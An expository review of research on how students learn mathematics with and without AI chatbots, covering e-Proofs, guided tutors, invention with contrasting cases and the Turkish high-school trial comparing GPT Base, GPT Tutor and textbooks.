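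Roy, Inglis and Alcock (2017), in *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs*, then tested whether e-Proofs helped. They randomly assigned students to study an unfamiliar theorem, Cauchy's generalized mean value theorem, for 15 minutes, either as an e-Proof or on a printed page with no extra explanation. Both groups took a comprehension test immediately and the same test again two weeks later. During both tests they had a short version of the proof to refer to. Roy (2014), in *Evaluating novel pedagogy in higher education*, the doctoral thesis behind the paper, gives the average scores out of 18:

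| Group | Students | Immediately | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-Proof | 21 | 11.2 | 8.4 |
| Printed proof | 28 | 10.4 | 9.4 |

The e-Proof group lost 2.8 points and the printed-proof group about one, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). Scores fell more in the e-Proof group among both stronger and weaker students. If the study had ended after the immediate test, e-Proofs would have seemed harmless and popular.

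This small experiment used only one theorem, and the e-Proof group's scores fell more steeply partly because they started slightly higher. Averaged over both tests, the two groups scored almost the same. Eight of the 57 students who began didn't take the later test. The results are reasonable evidence that the benefit of a good explanation can fade quickly, and weaker evidence that students who get one end up behind. Roy also describes a third group, who heard a live lecture on the proof and did better than both of the others, but the comparison isn't fair because the lecture lasted 21 minutes instead of 15.

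To find out why the e-Proof group forgot more, the researchers tracked the eyes of 34 students as they read two proofs in each format. People's eyes rest longer on each spot when the reading is more demanding. On average, students' eyes rested for 301 milliseconds on a printed proof, 300 on an e-Proof while the recording played, and 287 on an e-Proof with the recording off. Roy and colleagues suggest that students worked less hard on the text when they knew an explanation was available. The difference is small and eye movements are an indirect sign of thinking, but the suggestion fits the test scores.

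E-Proofs are the closest earlier test of how a chatbot's fluent explanations affect students. The students' own lecturer provided correct, patient explanations of each line, so bad explanations can't account for the faster forgetting.

### What a chatbot can do that a recording cannot

A chatbot can answer a student's own question, whereas a recording gives every student the same explanation. If she asks whether the product of the listed primes plus one is always prime, any current model will answer that it isn't and will probably give 30031 as a counterexample. This is better than an e-Proof, but a student who thinks she has understood Euclid's proof has no reason to ask.

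A chatbot can also ask questions, which may matter more. It could ask her which prime is missing from the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, and let her work it out. The University of Warwick has built *SE-Coach*, which uses AI to question students about each statement of a proof. Its web page cites a study by Hodds and colleagues, who used slides and booklets without AI. Some evidence from calculus suggests that a model can support self-explanation. In *Practice Less, Explain More* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), some of the 92 participants explained their steps and others only solved problems. Support from a language model improved the quality of explanations on transfer problems.

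Students can also ask a model about a proof and then reconstruct it themselves. The MIT mathematician Pavel Etingof recommends this to young researchers in *Use of AI in mathematical research* (2026). He suggests asking a model to elaborate on any step that is hard to follow, and adds, "But at the end you should write your own proof!"

### Language models in courses on proof

The best test so far comes from a Carnegie Mellon University course on logic, sets and proof writing. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 75 students to get access to two AI tools after the first midterm and 78 others to get it after the second. One tool was a chatbot set up as a guided tutor. The other commented on a proof that the student had already written.

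While only the first group had access, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher. On the second midterm, which everyone took without AI, the first group scored 2.47 points lower after adjustment for first-midterm scores (95% confidence interval −5.60 to 0.66). The estimate suggests harm, but chance could explain it. If marks were spread as widely as on the first midterm, the loss would be about 0.2 SD, and the interval would run from a loss of nearly half an SD to a very small gain. A sizeable benefit is therefore unlikely.

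This randomized trial included an unassisted test of proof writing, but it tested access to two tools together, both intended to make students think. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) add in *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, an earlier report on the same course, that students could use other AI tools for homework and that nobody measured how long they worked. Some students waiting for access may well have been using ChatGPT, which would shrink any difference between the groups. No controlled trial seems to have compared students who read a model's proof with students who reconstruct it, and then tested both groups without the model.

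In the chat records, 51 of the 106 students who used the chatbot after everyone had access opened at least one session by asking for a complete answer. Among students with the same earlier exam score and the same confidence, each additional 100 messages was associated with a score about three points lower on the next exam. Requests for comments on a finished attempt had no such association. Students chose how much to use each tool, so those who were struggling may have sent more messages.

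One of the chats shows how a student can leave the work of a proof to the chatbot even when it doesn't give the full solution. The problem was to find a number x that leaves remainder a when divided by n and remainder b when divided by m, where n and m have no common factor. It also gave two numbers, r and s, such that mr leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, and ns leaves remainder 1 when divided by m. The student promised to try to make sense of the solution. The chatbot proposed x = ams + bnr and asked the student to check it by substituting, and the student replied, "Could you do the next step".

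The formula was wrong because the chatbot had swapped r and s. For example, if n = 3 and m = 7, then r = 1 and s = 5. For remainders a = 1 and b = 0, the chatbot's formula gives 35, which leaves remainder 2 on division by 3 instead of 1. The correct formula, amr + bns, gives 7, which leaves the right remainders. The check that the student declined to do would have exposed the mistake. The chatbot ran on a 2024 model, GPT-4o, and current models make such mistakes much less often at this level. But even with a correct formula, the student would still have missed why each term leaves remainder 0 on one division and the required remainder on the other, which is the whole idea of the proof.

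Students can also have a chatbot do their self-explanation for them. Kontorovich and Wallach (2026), in *What the submission does not show*, followed 23 first-year linear algebra students at a teacher education college in Israel, whose lecturer encouraged them to use chatbots for certain homework problems. In one task, the students received a complete proof that a product of two matrices AB is invertible exactly when A and B both are, and had to explain why each step was valid through dialogue with a chatbot. Most of these conversations were short, and 13% of the students' messages asked the chatbot to judge an idea of their own, compared with 33% in an earlier task where they had to find the solution themselves. Across the study's three tasks, about two thirds of the submissions were the chatbot's text with only minor changes.

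Kontorovich and Wallach warn against concluding that these students did no thinking. One of them, whom they call Hanna, submitted a solution almost identical to the chatbot's, but she had first asked it to explain two terms she didn't understand and had tested a conjecture of her own. None of this was visible in what she handed in. The study had no unassisted test, so it doesn't show whether Hanna learned more than a classmate who pasted in the problem and copied the reply. *Gen AI in Proof-based Math Courses* (2025), a pilot study of two algebra courses and a topology course, has the same limitation. It relied on surveys and interviews, which record how students used the models and what they thought of them, but not what they could prove alone.

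## Inventing notation and other representations

A student who rebuilds Euclid's proof from memory still uses her book's symbols, p₁, p₂, …, pₙ and N, so someone else has decided which quantities to name. Most mathematics and physics courses likewise have students use density, velocity graphs and the standard deviation long before they could say what problem each one solves. Some researchers have students invent a *representation* first, meaning a symbol, diagram, graph or measure that stands for some part of a situation. Students who invent one have to decide what matters in the situation and what to leave out, which they don't have to do when they are given the finished version.

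### A number for spread

Suppose a teacher asks for one number that shows how spread out a set of values is, and gives the sets 4, 5, 6 and 1, 5, 9. Both have a mean of 5, so the mean doesn't distinguish them. A student sensibly measures how far each value is from the mean. She gets −1, 0 and 1 for the first set and −4, 0 and 4 for the second. When she adds up the differences, she gets zero for both sets.

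Trying other sets won't help, because the differences from the mean always add up to zero. The mean of n values is their total divided by n, so subtracting it n times removes the whole total. Once she sees this, she knows she has to get rid of the minus signs. She can ignore them, which gives average distances of 2/3 and 8/3, or square the differences, which gives averages of 2/3 and 32/3.

Both methods put the sets in the right order, so she has no reason yet to prefer squares. But the teacher could add 3, 3, 7, 7 and 1, 5, 5, 9, which also have a mean of 5. If she ignores the signs, the average distance from the mean is 2 for both. If she squares the distances, the average is 4 for the first set and 8 for the second. She has to decide whether two values far from the mean and two equal to it are more spread out than four values at a moderate distance. If she thinks they are, squaring ranks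 the sets the way she wants. If the values are lengths in metres, her answer is in square metres, so she takes the square root to get the standard deviation.

A student who starts from the formula can calculate all of this without making any of these decisions. But few students would make them all without help. The teacher's sets help a lot, because the sets in each pair are alike in one respect and different in another. Psychologists call such sets *contrasting cases*.

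### Inventing before the formula

Schwartz and Bransford (1998) claimed in *A Time for Telling* that analyzing contrasting cases prepares people to learn from a lecture. Students who had invented graphs for simplified data from classic psychology experiments learned more from a later lecture than students who had summarized a chapter about the same experiments. Daniel Schwartz and Taylor Martin then had some ninth-graders invent measures of variability, much like the student above, while others learned a method and practiced it. The students who invented measures did better on a transfer problem than those who practiced if they first got a worked example to learn from. Without the example, the two groups did equally well.

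John Sweller objected that these experiments changed several things at once. The inventors had specially designed cases and also got their explanation later, so nobody could tell which of the two had helped. *Missed in Plain Sight*, a set of talk slides by Schwartz, Chase and colleagues, describes another challenge, from a colleague named Carl, who asked Schwartz why he didn't just tell students the idea before they practiced. Schwartz answered that students pay attention to what a teacher tells them and so fail to see what the teacher is talking about. Carl said this would be a good thing to show.

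*Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases* (Schwartz, Chase and colleagues, 2011) reports the experiments that followed. In the first, 128 eighth-graders at a mixed-income school learned about density from a worksheet on three companies that transport clowns by bus. Each company had two buses of different sizes but packed both equally tightly, with one, two or three clowns per compartment depending on the company. Within each class, the researchers randomly assigned students to one of two lessons. In one, students read an explanation of density, the formula and a worked example, and then calculated the density for each company. In the other, students had to invent a "crowdedness index" for the same worksheet, following a few rules such as using the same procedure for every company.

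The next day, everyone redrew the worksheet from memory. Three more lessons followed the same pattern, on the popping rate of popcorn machines, the purity of gold and the speed of race cars. The formula-first students also heard a lecture on ratios in physics after the clown lesson. The inventors heard it only when they had finished inventing. These are the average scores:

| Test | Inventing first | Formula first |
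|---|---|---|
| Redrawing the ratios of clowns to compartments | 76% | 52% |
| Redrawing surface details | 27% | 31% |
| Word problems on density and speed | 70% | 75% |
| Using a ratio to describe the stiffness of trampolines, three weeks later | 54% | 23% |

The differences in surface details and word problems were small enough to be due to chance, but the difference on the trampoline problem was 0.66 SD. That problem showed people standing on mats that sagged by different amounts, and a good answer divided the number of people by the sag. Many students used only the number of people or only the sag. Of those who didn't use ratios, only 1% put the mats in the right order of stiffness.

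About a fifth of the formula-first students added the density formula when they redrew the worksheet, though it wasn't on the original. They remembered the ratios barely better than their classmates who didn't add it. It seems a student can know the formula well without noticing what it describes.

A second experiment, with 120 students at the same school and instructors who didn't know the hypothesis, gave similar results. In video of some pairs at work, those given the formula went through the companies one at a time and switched between them six times on average, while inventing pairs averaged 20 switches. One inventing pair switched 42 times and never found the ratio. Overall, though, the inventing students got 85% of their worksheet answers right, against 92% for students given the formula first. Since they mostly succeeded, unlike students in the productive failure lessons, the benefit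 can't have come from failure itself. Students with below-average science grades gained about as much from inventing as the others.

Because both groups had the same cases, this is a good answer to Sweller's objection. But Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the formula-first students might have done better if the teacher had pointed out the ratios in the clown worksheet before they started it. The comparison was with a common way of teaching, and a better explanation might have narrowed the gap.

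### When studying the solution works better

*How preparation-for-learning with a worked versus an open inventing problem* (Glogger-Frey, Treier and Renkl, 2022) compared inventing with reading a worked solution to the same problem. All 45 student teachers saw the same contrasting cases, which were four extracts from pupils' learning journals that varied in how detailed and how original the pupils' ideas were. Some had 15 minutes to invent criteria for judging the extracts, while the others spent 15 minutes studying the extracts with an expert's criteria and ratings filled in. Everyone then took the same computer lesson, and the worked solution was the better preparation for it.

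This repeated the result of two earlier experiments, one with 42 student teachers and one with 40 eighth-graders. The student teachers who invented solutions were more curious and more aware of what they didn't know, but those who had read the solution learned more. According to a columnist for TIE, a publication for international schools, the researchers suggested that some inventors stuck to their own poor solutions after the lesson had offered a better one. In both groups, the learners who succeeded were those who noticed the critical features of the cases.

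That last finding makes the two sets of results easier to reconcile. The formula-first students in California could apply their formula without comparing the companies, whereas the German solution-readers were given the comparison, along with what to look for. Practice may matter too, a possibility that *Learning from direct instruction* (2017) explored in an experiment with 99 eighth-graders. The California students invented something in four lessons, and the student teachers only once. Students may also find it easier to check their own crowdedness index than their own criteria for a good journal entry, because anyone can see which bus is more crowded. The German experiments were small, but they are serious evidence against the idea that students must invent an idea to understand it.

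### The dispute over minimal guidance

These experiments are part of what Lee and Anderson (2013), in *Student Learning*, call a "seemingly unending controversy" about how much guidance learners need. The best-known text in this debate is *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006), in which Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark used cognitive load theory to argue that discovery, inquiry and problem-based learning leave beginners searching for solutions instead of learning. They also argued that the way scientists discover things is a poor model for how beginners should learn them. On this view, students should be taught the standard deviation rather than asked to invent it.

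In 2007, Cindy Hmelo-Silver, Ravit Golan Duncan and Clark Chinn objected to the grouping because good inquiry and problem-based lessons contain plenty of guidance, including prompts, structured tasks and short lectures when students need them. Deanna Kuhn replied the same year that the best method depends on what schools want students to learn, and that learning how to investigate is also a goal. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark held to their view that beginners do best with full explanations.

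The critique is a strong argument against giving students two sets of numbers and no further help. It applies less well to the clown lessons, in which the researchers designed the cases, set rules for the index and gave an explanation at the end. Schwartz and colleagues add that the studies favoring explanation first mostly taught procedures with several steps, such as how to set up a controlled experiment. In their own results too, inventing gave no advantage on word problems. But the German experiments support Kirschner, Sweller and Clark on a narrower point, because the students who invented also had designed cases and a lesson afterwards, and still learned less.

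### Children inventing graphs

Students can also invent whole systems of notation if a teacher gives them enough time. *Inventing Graphing* (diSessa, Hammer and colleagues, 1991) describes eight sixth-graders at a private school in Oakland, California, who spent five class sessions on one problem. They had to show on paper, as simply as possible, the motion of a motorist who speeds across the desert, stops short at a cactus for a drink, and drives slowly away.

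On the first day they showed higher speed with dots spaced farther apart or with longer chalk lines. A boy the researchers call Mitchel used slanted lines, horizontal for top speed and vertical for a stop. Another drawing marked the stop with an equals sign, and a classmate complained that nobody would take that to mean the car had stopped. Mitchel was proud that his vertical line needed no special symbol, because stopping was just the end of slowing down. On the third day he joined his slanted lines end to end, another boy suggested putting a grid on them, and most of the class drew graphs of speed.

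Most of these graphs had distance on the horizontal axis. The next day the teacher asked whether it should be distance or time. The children wanted the graph to show how long the car stood at the cactus, which requires a stretch of line at zero speed. But with distance on the horizontal axis, as one boy put it, "It would be going a distance at zero speed." So they chose time. Students usually learn to put time there as a rule, but these children had a reason for it.

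This is a case study with no control group, so it can't show that the children learned more than they would have from an ordinary lesson. Most of them already knew something about graphs. Their teacher was unusually skilled at running discussions and decided which ideas to return to, so this is another example of guiding students without giving them the answers. Some children still confused time with distance later in the course, and several drew a graph of speed instead of distance on the final exam. The study shows that eleven- and twelve-year-olds can judge a notation by what it leaves out. This surprised the researchers, who had planned only a day or so for the activity.

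### What private notation costs

One girl in the class, Amy, kept objecting that outsiders would never understand the drawings. The physicist Richard Feynman ran into the same problem as a teenager. In his memoir, *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!*, he says he disliked the standard symbols of trigonometry because "sin f" looked like s times i times n times f. He replaced "sin" with a Greek sigma whose top extended over the f, like a square root sign. For the tangent he used a tau with an extended top. For the inverse sine he used a mirror image of the sigma, because sin⁻¹ looked to him like one divided by the sine.

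Feynman had a point, because sin²x means the square of sin x, so a reader could expect sin⁻¹x to mean 1/sin x. It means the angle whose sine is x. To design a better symbol, he had to be clear about the difference between a reciprocal and an inverse, which many students confuse. He thought his symbols were at least as good as the standard ones. Then he used them without thinking while explaining something to another student, who had no idea what they were. He realized that he needed the standard symbols to talk to anyone else, and eventually gave up his own.

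Students' time is better spent deciding what to measure or plot than inventing symbols. There are reasons to measure or plot one thing rather than another, but the shape of a symbol is mostly convention, and a student who invents a new one will have to unlearn it. Inventing is still slow. Eight children and a teacher needed most of a week to arrive at a graph that a textbook introduces on one page.

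### When a language model supplies the notation

If a student asks a chatbot how to measure the spread of 4, 5, 6 and 1, 5, 9, it will name the standard deviation, give the formula and work out both answers. It will probably also explain that the differences from the mean add up to zero. She loses the chance to add them up herself, be puzzled by the zero and wonder what to do about it. She also never has to decide whether values far from the mean should count for more.

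None of the experiments above involved a language model, so we can only extrapolate from them to chatbots. A student who gets a formula from a chatbot is probably most like the formula-first group in the clown lessons. If so, she will do fine on ordinary exercises about the standard deviation but worse when a new situation calls for a measure that nobody has named for her. But a chatbot can also compare the cases and point out what differs, as the German worked solutions did, and then she might learn more from reading than from inventing.

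In *Learning with LLMs*, John Wu thinks that a beginner may as well take the definition of the covariance matrix, which extends the averaging of squared differences to several quantities, from a textbook, Wikipedia or Claude. She needs to see the idea many times before it means anything, and he thinks rederiving it is more useful later. The clown experiments suggest that students should try to invent an idea as simple as density before they are given its definition, at least when a teacher has good cases ready. Wu may well be right about something as complicated as a covariance matrix.

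A student could also ask a model for the cases and do the inventing herself. If she proposes measuring spread by the largest value minus the smallest, she can ask for two sets that her measure fails to distinguish, such as 1, 5, 5, 5, 9 and 1, 1, 5, 9, 9, which both have a mean of 5 and a range of 8. She could then try to improve her measure before asking for the standard one.

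## Chatbots that give answers during mathematics practice

A student with a page of exercises to finish can type each one into a chatbot and copy the reply. Hamsa Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania told Knowledge at Wharton, her business school's magazine, that teachers struggling with this kind of copying prompted a large trial. She and her colleagues compared practice using a chatbot that gives answers, practice using a guided tutor, and practice using a textbook.

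### Three kinds of help in fifty classrooms

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Nearly 1,000 students from about 50 classes in grades 9 to 11 took part. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. The 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes the problems and the chatbots' instructions.

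In each session the teacher reviewed a topic and solved an example or two on the board. Then the students worked on practice problems, with a different kind of help depending on their class. Finally they took an exam without books, notes or laptops. Every exam problem was similar to one in the practice set.

In one tenth-grade practice problem, students had to find how many ways 12 people can form three teams of four. Choosing four people for the first team and four of the remaining eight for the second gives 495 × 70 = 34,650 ways. Because the teams have no names, this counts each grouping six times, once for every order of the three teams, so the answer is 34,650 ÷ 6 = 5,775. On the exam, students had to find how many ways 15 people can form three teams of five called A, B and C. These teams have names, so the answer is 756,756, with no division by six. A student who had worked out why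 the first problem required dividing by six would know not to do it again, but one who had copied the solution could easily do it out of habit.

One group of classes practiced with only textbooks and notes. The other two groups also had laptops with a chat window that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. One version, GPT Base, had hidden instructions to help the student through the current problem and follow the student's wishes carefully, so a student who asked for the solution usually got one.

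GPT Tutor looked the same but had much longer instructions, which told the model to ask for the student's own work first, then give small hints, and never give the full solution. The instructions also contained the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes. For example, one problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, and the notes warned that a student might take the slope to be 2, the number in front of x, instead of 2/3.

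The study was carefully designed. The school already assigned students to ordinary classes at random, so the researchers could assign whole classes and still have comparable groups. They left the honors classes out of the main analysis. Independent graders marked the work. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades, so students had a reason to try on each.

### Higher practice scores, lower exam scores

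The table shows average scores out of 100. Each chatbot group's score is the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of its chatbot, adjusted for earlier grades, teachers and graders.

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

During practice, GPT Base raised scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor students scored about the same as the textbook group.

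The 17% loss sounds larger than it is because the exam was hard. The GPT Base students scored 5.4 points lower on the 100-point exam than the textbook group, which is 17% of that group's average of 32.1. If the average had been 80, the same difference would have been only 7%. The exam scores had a standard deviation of 27.7 points, so the loss was about 0.19 SD. If the scores followed a bell curve, a loss of this size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile.

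The researchers' margin of error for the loss runs from about 1 to 10 points, or 0.04 to 0.35 SD. Before the trial, they registered a plan to compare unadjusted averages, which gives a smaller loss of 3.5 points, or 0.13 SD. Other analyses give losses between 4 and 7 points. All of these losses are statistically significant, so the harm is probably real, but it may be a good deal smaller than the headline figure.

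The study found no significant difference for GPT Tutor, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so a gain or loss of more than about 0.1 SD is unlikely. Students who used it scored more than twice as high in practice as students who worked from a textbook, but learned about as much. One reason may be that GPT Tutor told students whether a proposed answer was right, and many of them sent it guesses to check, so some of the extra practice marks may have come from repeated guessing. Alp Sungu, another of the researchers, says in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) that they tested only one tool with fairly simple instructions, and other guided tutors may well do better.

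The practice scores would also have misled a teacher about who was catching up. GPT Base raised practice scores by about 18 points for students with below-average grades and 10 points for the others. Both chatbots narrowed the range of marks within a class during practice, but on the exam the range was as wide as in the textbook classes.

### What the students typed

To look for the reason, the researchers used software to sort students' first messages on each problem into groups, then labeled the groups by hand. In the first session with GPT Base, 38% of first messages just repeated the text of the problem, 29% asked for the answer, and 8% asked for help. By the fourth session, 26% repeated the problem, 36% asked for the answer, and 9% asked for help.

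Only a small fraction of students completed a session with GPT Base without sending a message that merely asked for the answer or repeated the problem. Repeating the problem was in practice a request for a solution, because GPT Base already had the problem in its instructions. The category for requests for help was, if anything, broad, since it included messages like "can u solve this question".

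The GPT Tutor students started out in much the same way, with 31% of first messages repeating the problem, though 27% proposed an answer. By the fourth session, 24% of first messages proposed an answer, 22% asked for help, and only 13% repeated the problem. These students also spent about two minutes longer per session in the chat than the GPT Base students, who averaged 15.5 minutes. Classes were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so the difference is unlikely to be due to lazier students in the GPT Base classes. Students seem to ask for answers less when the chatbot doesn't give them.

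But chat records can't show what a student did on paper. She may have tried the problem for ten minutes before asking for the answer, or read the reply closely and then solved the problem again by herself. To find out whether students had learned from the solutions, Bastani and colleagues used the fact that many of the solutions were wrong.

### What happened when the chatbot was wrong

GPT-4 often got these problems wrong. When the researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Its method was wrong in 42% of cases, and in 8% the method was right but it made an arithmetic mistake.

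This suggests two ways GPT Base could have lowered exam scores. Students might have learned bad methods from its wrong solutions, or they might have copied its solutions, right or wrong, and missed the practice. If the first explanation were correct, students should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions GPT-4 got wrong.

The chatbot's mistakes strongly affected students' practice scores. Bastani and colleagues estimate that on problems GPT-4 always solved correctly, the GPT Base students scored 36 points higher than the textbook group, about the same advantage as the GPT Tutor students had. On problems where GPT-4's method was always wrong, the GPT Base students scored about 9 points lower than the textbook group. They were evidently handing in what the chatbot gave them.

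GPT-4's wrong methods made little difference on the exam. The estimated loss was about 3 points larger when GPT-4's method on the practice version was always wrong than when it was never wrong, and that difference could easily be chance. So students don't seem to have learned many wrong methods. They don't seem to have learned much from the correct solutions either, or they would have done noticeably better on the matching exam problems. This doesn't fit well with the idea that they used the solutions as worked examples.

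The margin of error on that estimate is about 8 points either way, though, so some students may have picked up wrong methods. The researchers also measured the error rates with their own questions, and the replies students saw may have differed. But the error rates predicted practice scores so well that they can't have been very inaccurate.

Bastani and colleagues give a second argument that students copied the chatbot's answers. High-school students are better at arithmetic than at choosing a method for a new problem, so students who read the solutions should have caught more of the chatbot's arithmetic mistakes than its wrong methods. But both kinds of error lowered practice scores by about the same amount. This evidence is weaker, because arithmetic mistakes were rare and a student can follow a solution carefully without redoing the multiplication.

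Laptops probably didn't cause the GPT Base students' lower exam scores. Screens could have distracted them, since the textbook group had no devices, but the GPT Tutor students had the same laptops and chat window and did not score lower than the textbook group.

### What the students thought they had learned

After each exam, students rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. The GPT Base students gave themselves about the same ratings as the textbook group, although they scored lower. The GPT Tutor students believed they had done better than the textbook group, but they had not.

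The researchers also asked how many minutes of the roughly half-hour exam students would give up to have the chatbot. GPT Base students offered about two minutes more than the textbook group, and GPT Tutor students almost four minutes more. This could be a sensible trade with GPT-4 available, so it doesn't prove that students were mistaken about their learning. The ratings are better evidence of that.

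This makes the harm hard for students to correct. A student who noticed that copying had left her unprepared could practice differently the following week, but the GPT Base students took four exams and still asked for answers as often in the last session as in the first. The trial did not measure how long they kept trying on the exam before giving up, which other researchers have studied with fraction problems.

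### Would a more accurate chatbot do less harm?

Current chatbots solve problems like these almost without mistakes and give the solution to anyone who asks. The Turkish trial didn't test such a chatbot. GPT Base gave answers but was wrong half the time, while GPT Tutor had the correct solutions but withheld them. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show how much of the difference in results came from accuracy and how much from withholding the answer.

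On exam problems whose practice versions GPT-4 always got right, the GPT Base students scored an estimated 3.5 points lower than the textbook group, compared with 5.4 points lower overall. As a rough guess, two thirds of the harm might remain with a chatbot that never made mistakes. But the margin of error for the 3.5-point estimate includes both no harm and the full 5.4 points. The problems that GPT-4 solved reliably in 2023 were also probably the easier ones, and students may lose more or less by skipping the work on harder problems.

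Accurate answers should help a student who reads solutions carefully, because she can use a correct solution as a worked example. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 participants in which ChatGPT's help on mathematics problems led to a learning gain of 17%, against about 2% without help. A student who copies without reading learns no more from a correct solution than from a wrong one. Accuracy may even encourage her to copy more, because GPT Base's users lost marks on the problems it got wrong, while a current chatbot would give them nearly full marks. The GPT Base trial provides no direct evidence on whether accuracy increases copying, since its students kept asking for answers even though half of the answers were wrong.

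The exam probably understates the harm, because students took it in the same 90-minute session, when they could still remember solutions they had read a few minutes earlier. An early test can hide a loss, as it seems to have done with rereading and with e-Proofs. If the textbook group's practice worked like self-testing, its lead over the GPT Base group would have grown with time. The lead could also have shrunk if students in both groups revised properly before their final exams. Sungu later worked on a trial with a week's delay and more than 6,000 middle-school students, described in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), but it tested structured support after mistakes, not a chatbot that gives answers.

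Students who practise with a chatbot at home may learn less than those in this school did. A teacher and a technician watched the school sessions, and students couldn't open other programs and had little else to do. Someone doing homework alone can finish the page in two minutes and stop. But the school's practice problems counted towards grades, which gave students a reason to copy that optional exercises wouldn't.

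It is harder to say how the novelty of chatbots affected the result. In autumn 2023 many of these students had little experience with them. Students now have more, and may have learned to ask better questions or just to get answers faster. The trial also covered only one school, where the teacher had already taught every topic and reviewed it that day. The harm could be smaller for students new to a topic, since full solutions help beginners more than students who know the basics, or larger for students who have no teacher to explain the topic first.

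### A tutor and two classmates played by a newer model

Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, tested a much newer model, GPT-5.2, on problems at about the level of the SAT, the American college entrance test. They studied whether it matters how many chatbots help a learner and what roles they play. Their participants were paid adults recruited online, rather than students in a class.

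Each participant got two problems, on topics such as probability and linear equations. One problem asked for the average speed of a round trip driven at 30 miles per hour one way and 50 the other. The answer is 37.5 miles per hour. If each way is 150 miles, for example, the 300-mile trip takes 5 + 3 = 8 hours. Many people answer 40, which is too high because the slower half takes longer.

Everyone first answered alone. One group then moved on without learning whether they had been right, while the others had a five-minute conversation about the problem. Some talked to "Bob", a guided tutor that gave hints and feedback. Others talked to two simulated classmates, "Alice", who understood the ideas but made arithmetic mistakes, and "Charlie", who calculated well but misunderstood concepts. On the round trip problem, Alice might divide 300 by 8 and get the wrong answer, while Charlie might average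 30 and 50. The last group talked to the tutor and both classmates.

After the lessons, participants played Tetris for a minute so that they couldn't hold the solutions in mind. They then solved the same two kinds of problem alone, with new numbers such as 40 and 60 miles per hour.

| Help during the lesson | Correct on the unassisted test |
|---|---|
| None | about 42% |
| Two classmates | about 48% |
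| Tutor | about 59% |
| Tutor and two classmates | about 65% |

Both groups with the tutor did significantly better than the group without help. The classmates made no significant difference, either alone or when added to the tutor. The evidence therefore supports only the benefit of the tutor, although Kumar and colleagues emphasize that the group with both scored highest. They calculated that they needed about 600 participants to detect differences of five percentage points. They recruited 614, but only 315 passed their checks for attention and authenticity, probably because many of the others were automated programs.

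The researchers' planned statistical analysis also failed to run on so little data, so they used simpler tests. These appear to treat each participant's two answers as if they came from different people, which makes differences look more certain than they are. The tutor's 17-point lead is probably large enough to remain statistically significant under a stricter test, but the six-point gap between the tutor alone and the full combination is not.

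This result looks better for chatbots than GPT Tutor's in Turkey, where students with a guided tutor did no better on the exam than students with textbooks. Much of the difference may come from the comparison groups. The Turkish textbook group had notes, a teacher's review and the same amount of time to practice, while the online group without help had no notes or review and spent up to ten minutes less on the material. A short conversation with a good human teacher, or perhaps a page of worked examples, might have helped as much as Bob did. The online test also came right after the lesson and covered very similar content, so it measured whether participants could repeat a method a minute later.

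Participants rated Alice lower than Charlie on nearly everything, including competence and trustworthiness. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people notice arithmetic mistakes more easily than conceptual ones, which Bastani and colleagues assumed about their students. Participants knew each classmate's weakness in advance, so the ratings may partly reflect those descriptions. But if the suggestion is right, students in Turkey who were reading GPT Base's solutions rather than just copying them should have caught many of its arithmetic mistakes, and the students there mostly didn't.

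Kumar and colleagues did not include a group that could ask GPT-5.2 for the solution. They also had every participant try each problem before getting help, whereas students using GPT Base could ask for the answer without trying the problem first.

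## Giving up sooner and misjudging one's own knowledge

The Turkish students who copied GPT Base's answers missed practice on the kind of problem on the exam. Copying might also harm learners less directly. People who get used to instant answers may give up sooner when they have to work alone. And if reading a clear solution feels like learning, they may not notice that they still need to practice.

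### Fractions with an assistant and then without

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States, recruited through the research platform Prolific. The first had 354 participants and took about 13 minutes. Everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, starting with sums like 3/5 + 1/4 and building up to three-step problems like ((2/3 + 1/4) × 6/7) ÷ 3/5. About half could use GPT-5 in a chat window beside the problems. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The others worked alone. Anyone who entered a wrong answer then saw the correct solution.

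The chat window then disappeared, and everyone had three problems to solve alone:

1. (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5
2. (3/4 − 1/2) × (2/3 + 1/4)
3. 3/4 ÷ 1/2

The answers are 11/20, 11/48 and 3/2. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone has stopped trying. Skipping is a reasonable but imperfect measure of persistence, since a person who has forgotten how to divide fractions may also skip.

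People who had used the assistant solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone, a difference of 0.45 SD. The assistant group also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%.

### Who was left in the first experiment

These averages leave out 49 people, 43 of the 163 in the control group and 6 of the 191 who had the assistant. The researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check. They also wanted to study only adults who could do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But a person who can't add fractions could easily get past that requirement by asking the assistant for three answers, while an equally weak person in the control group would be dropped.

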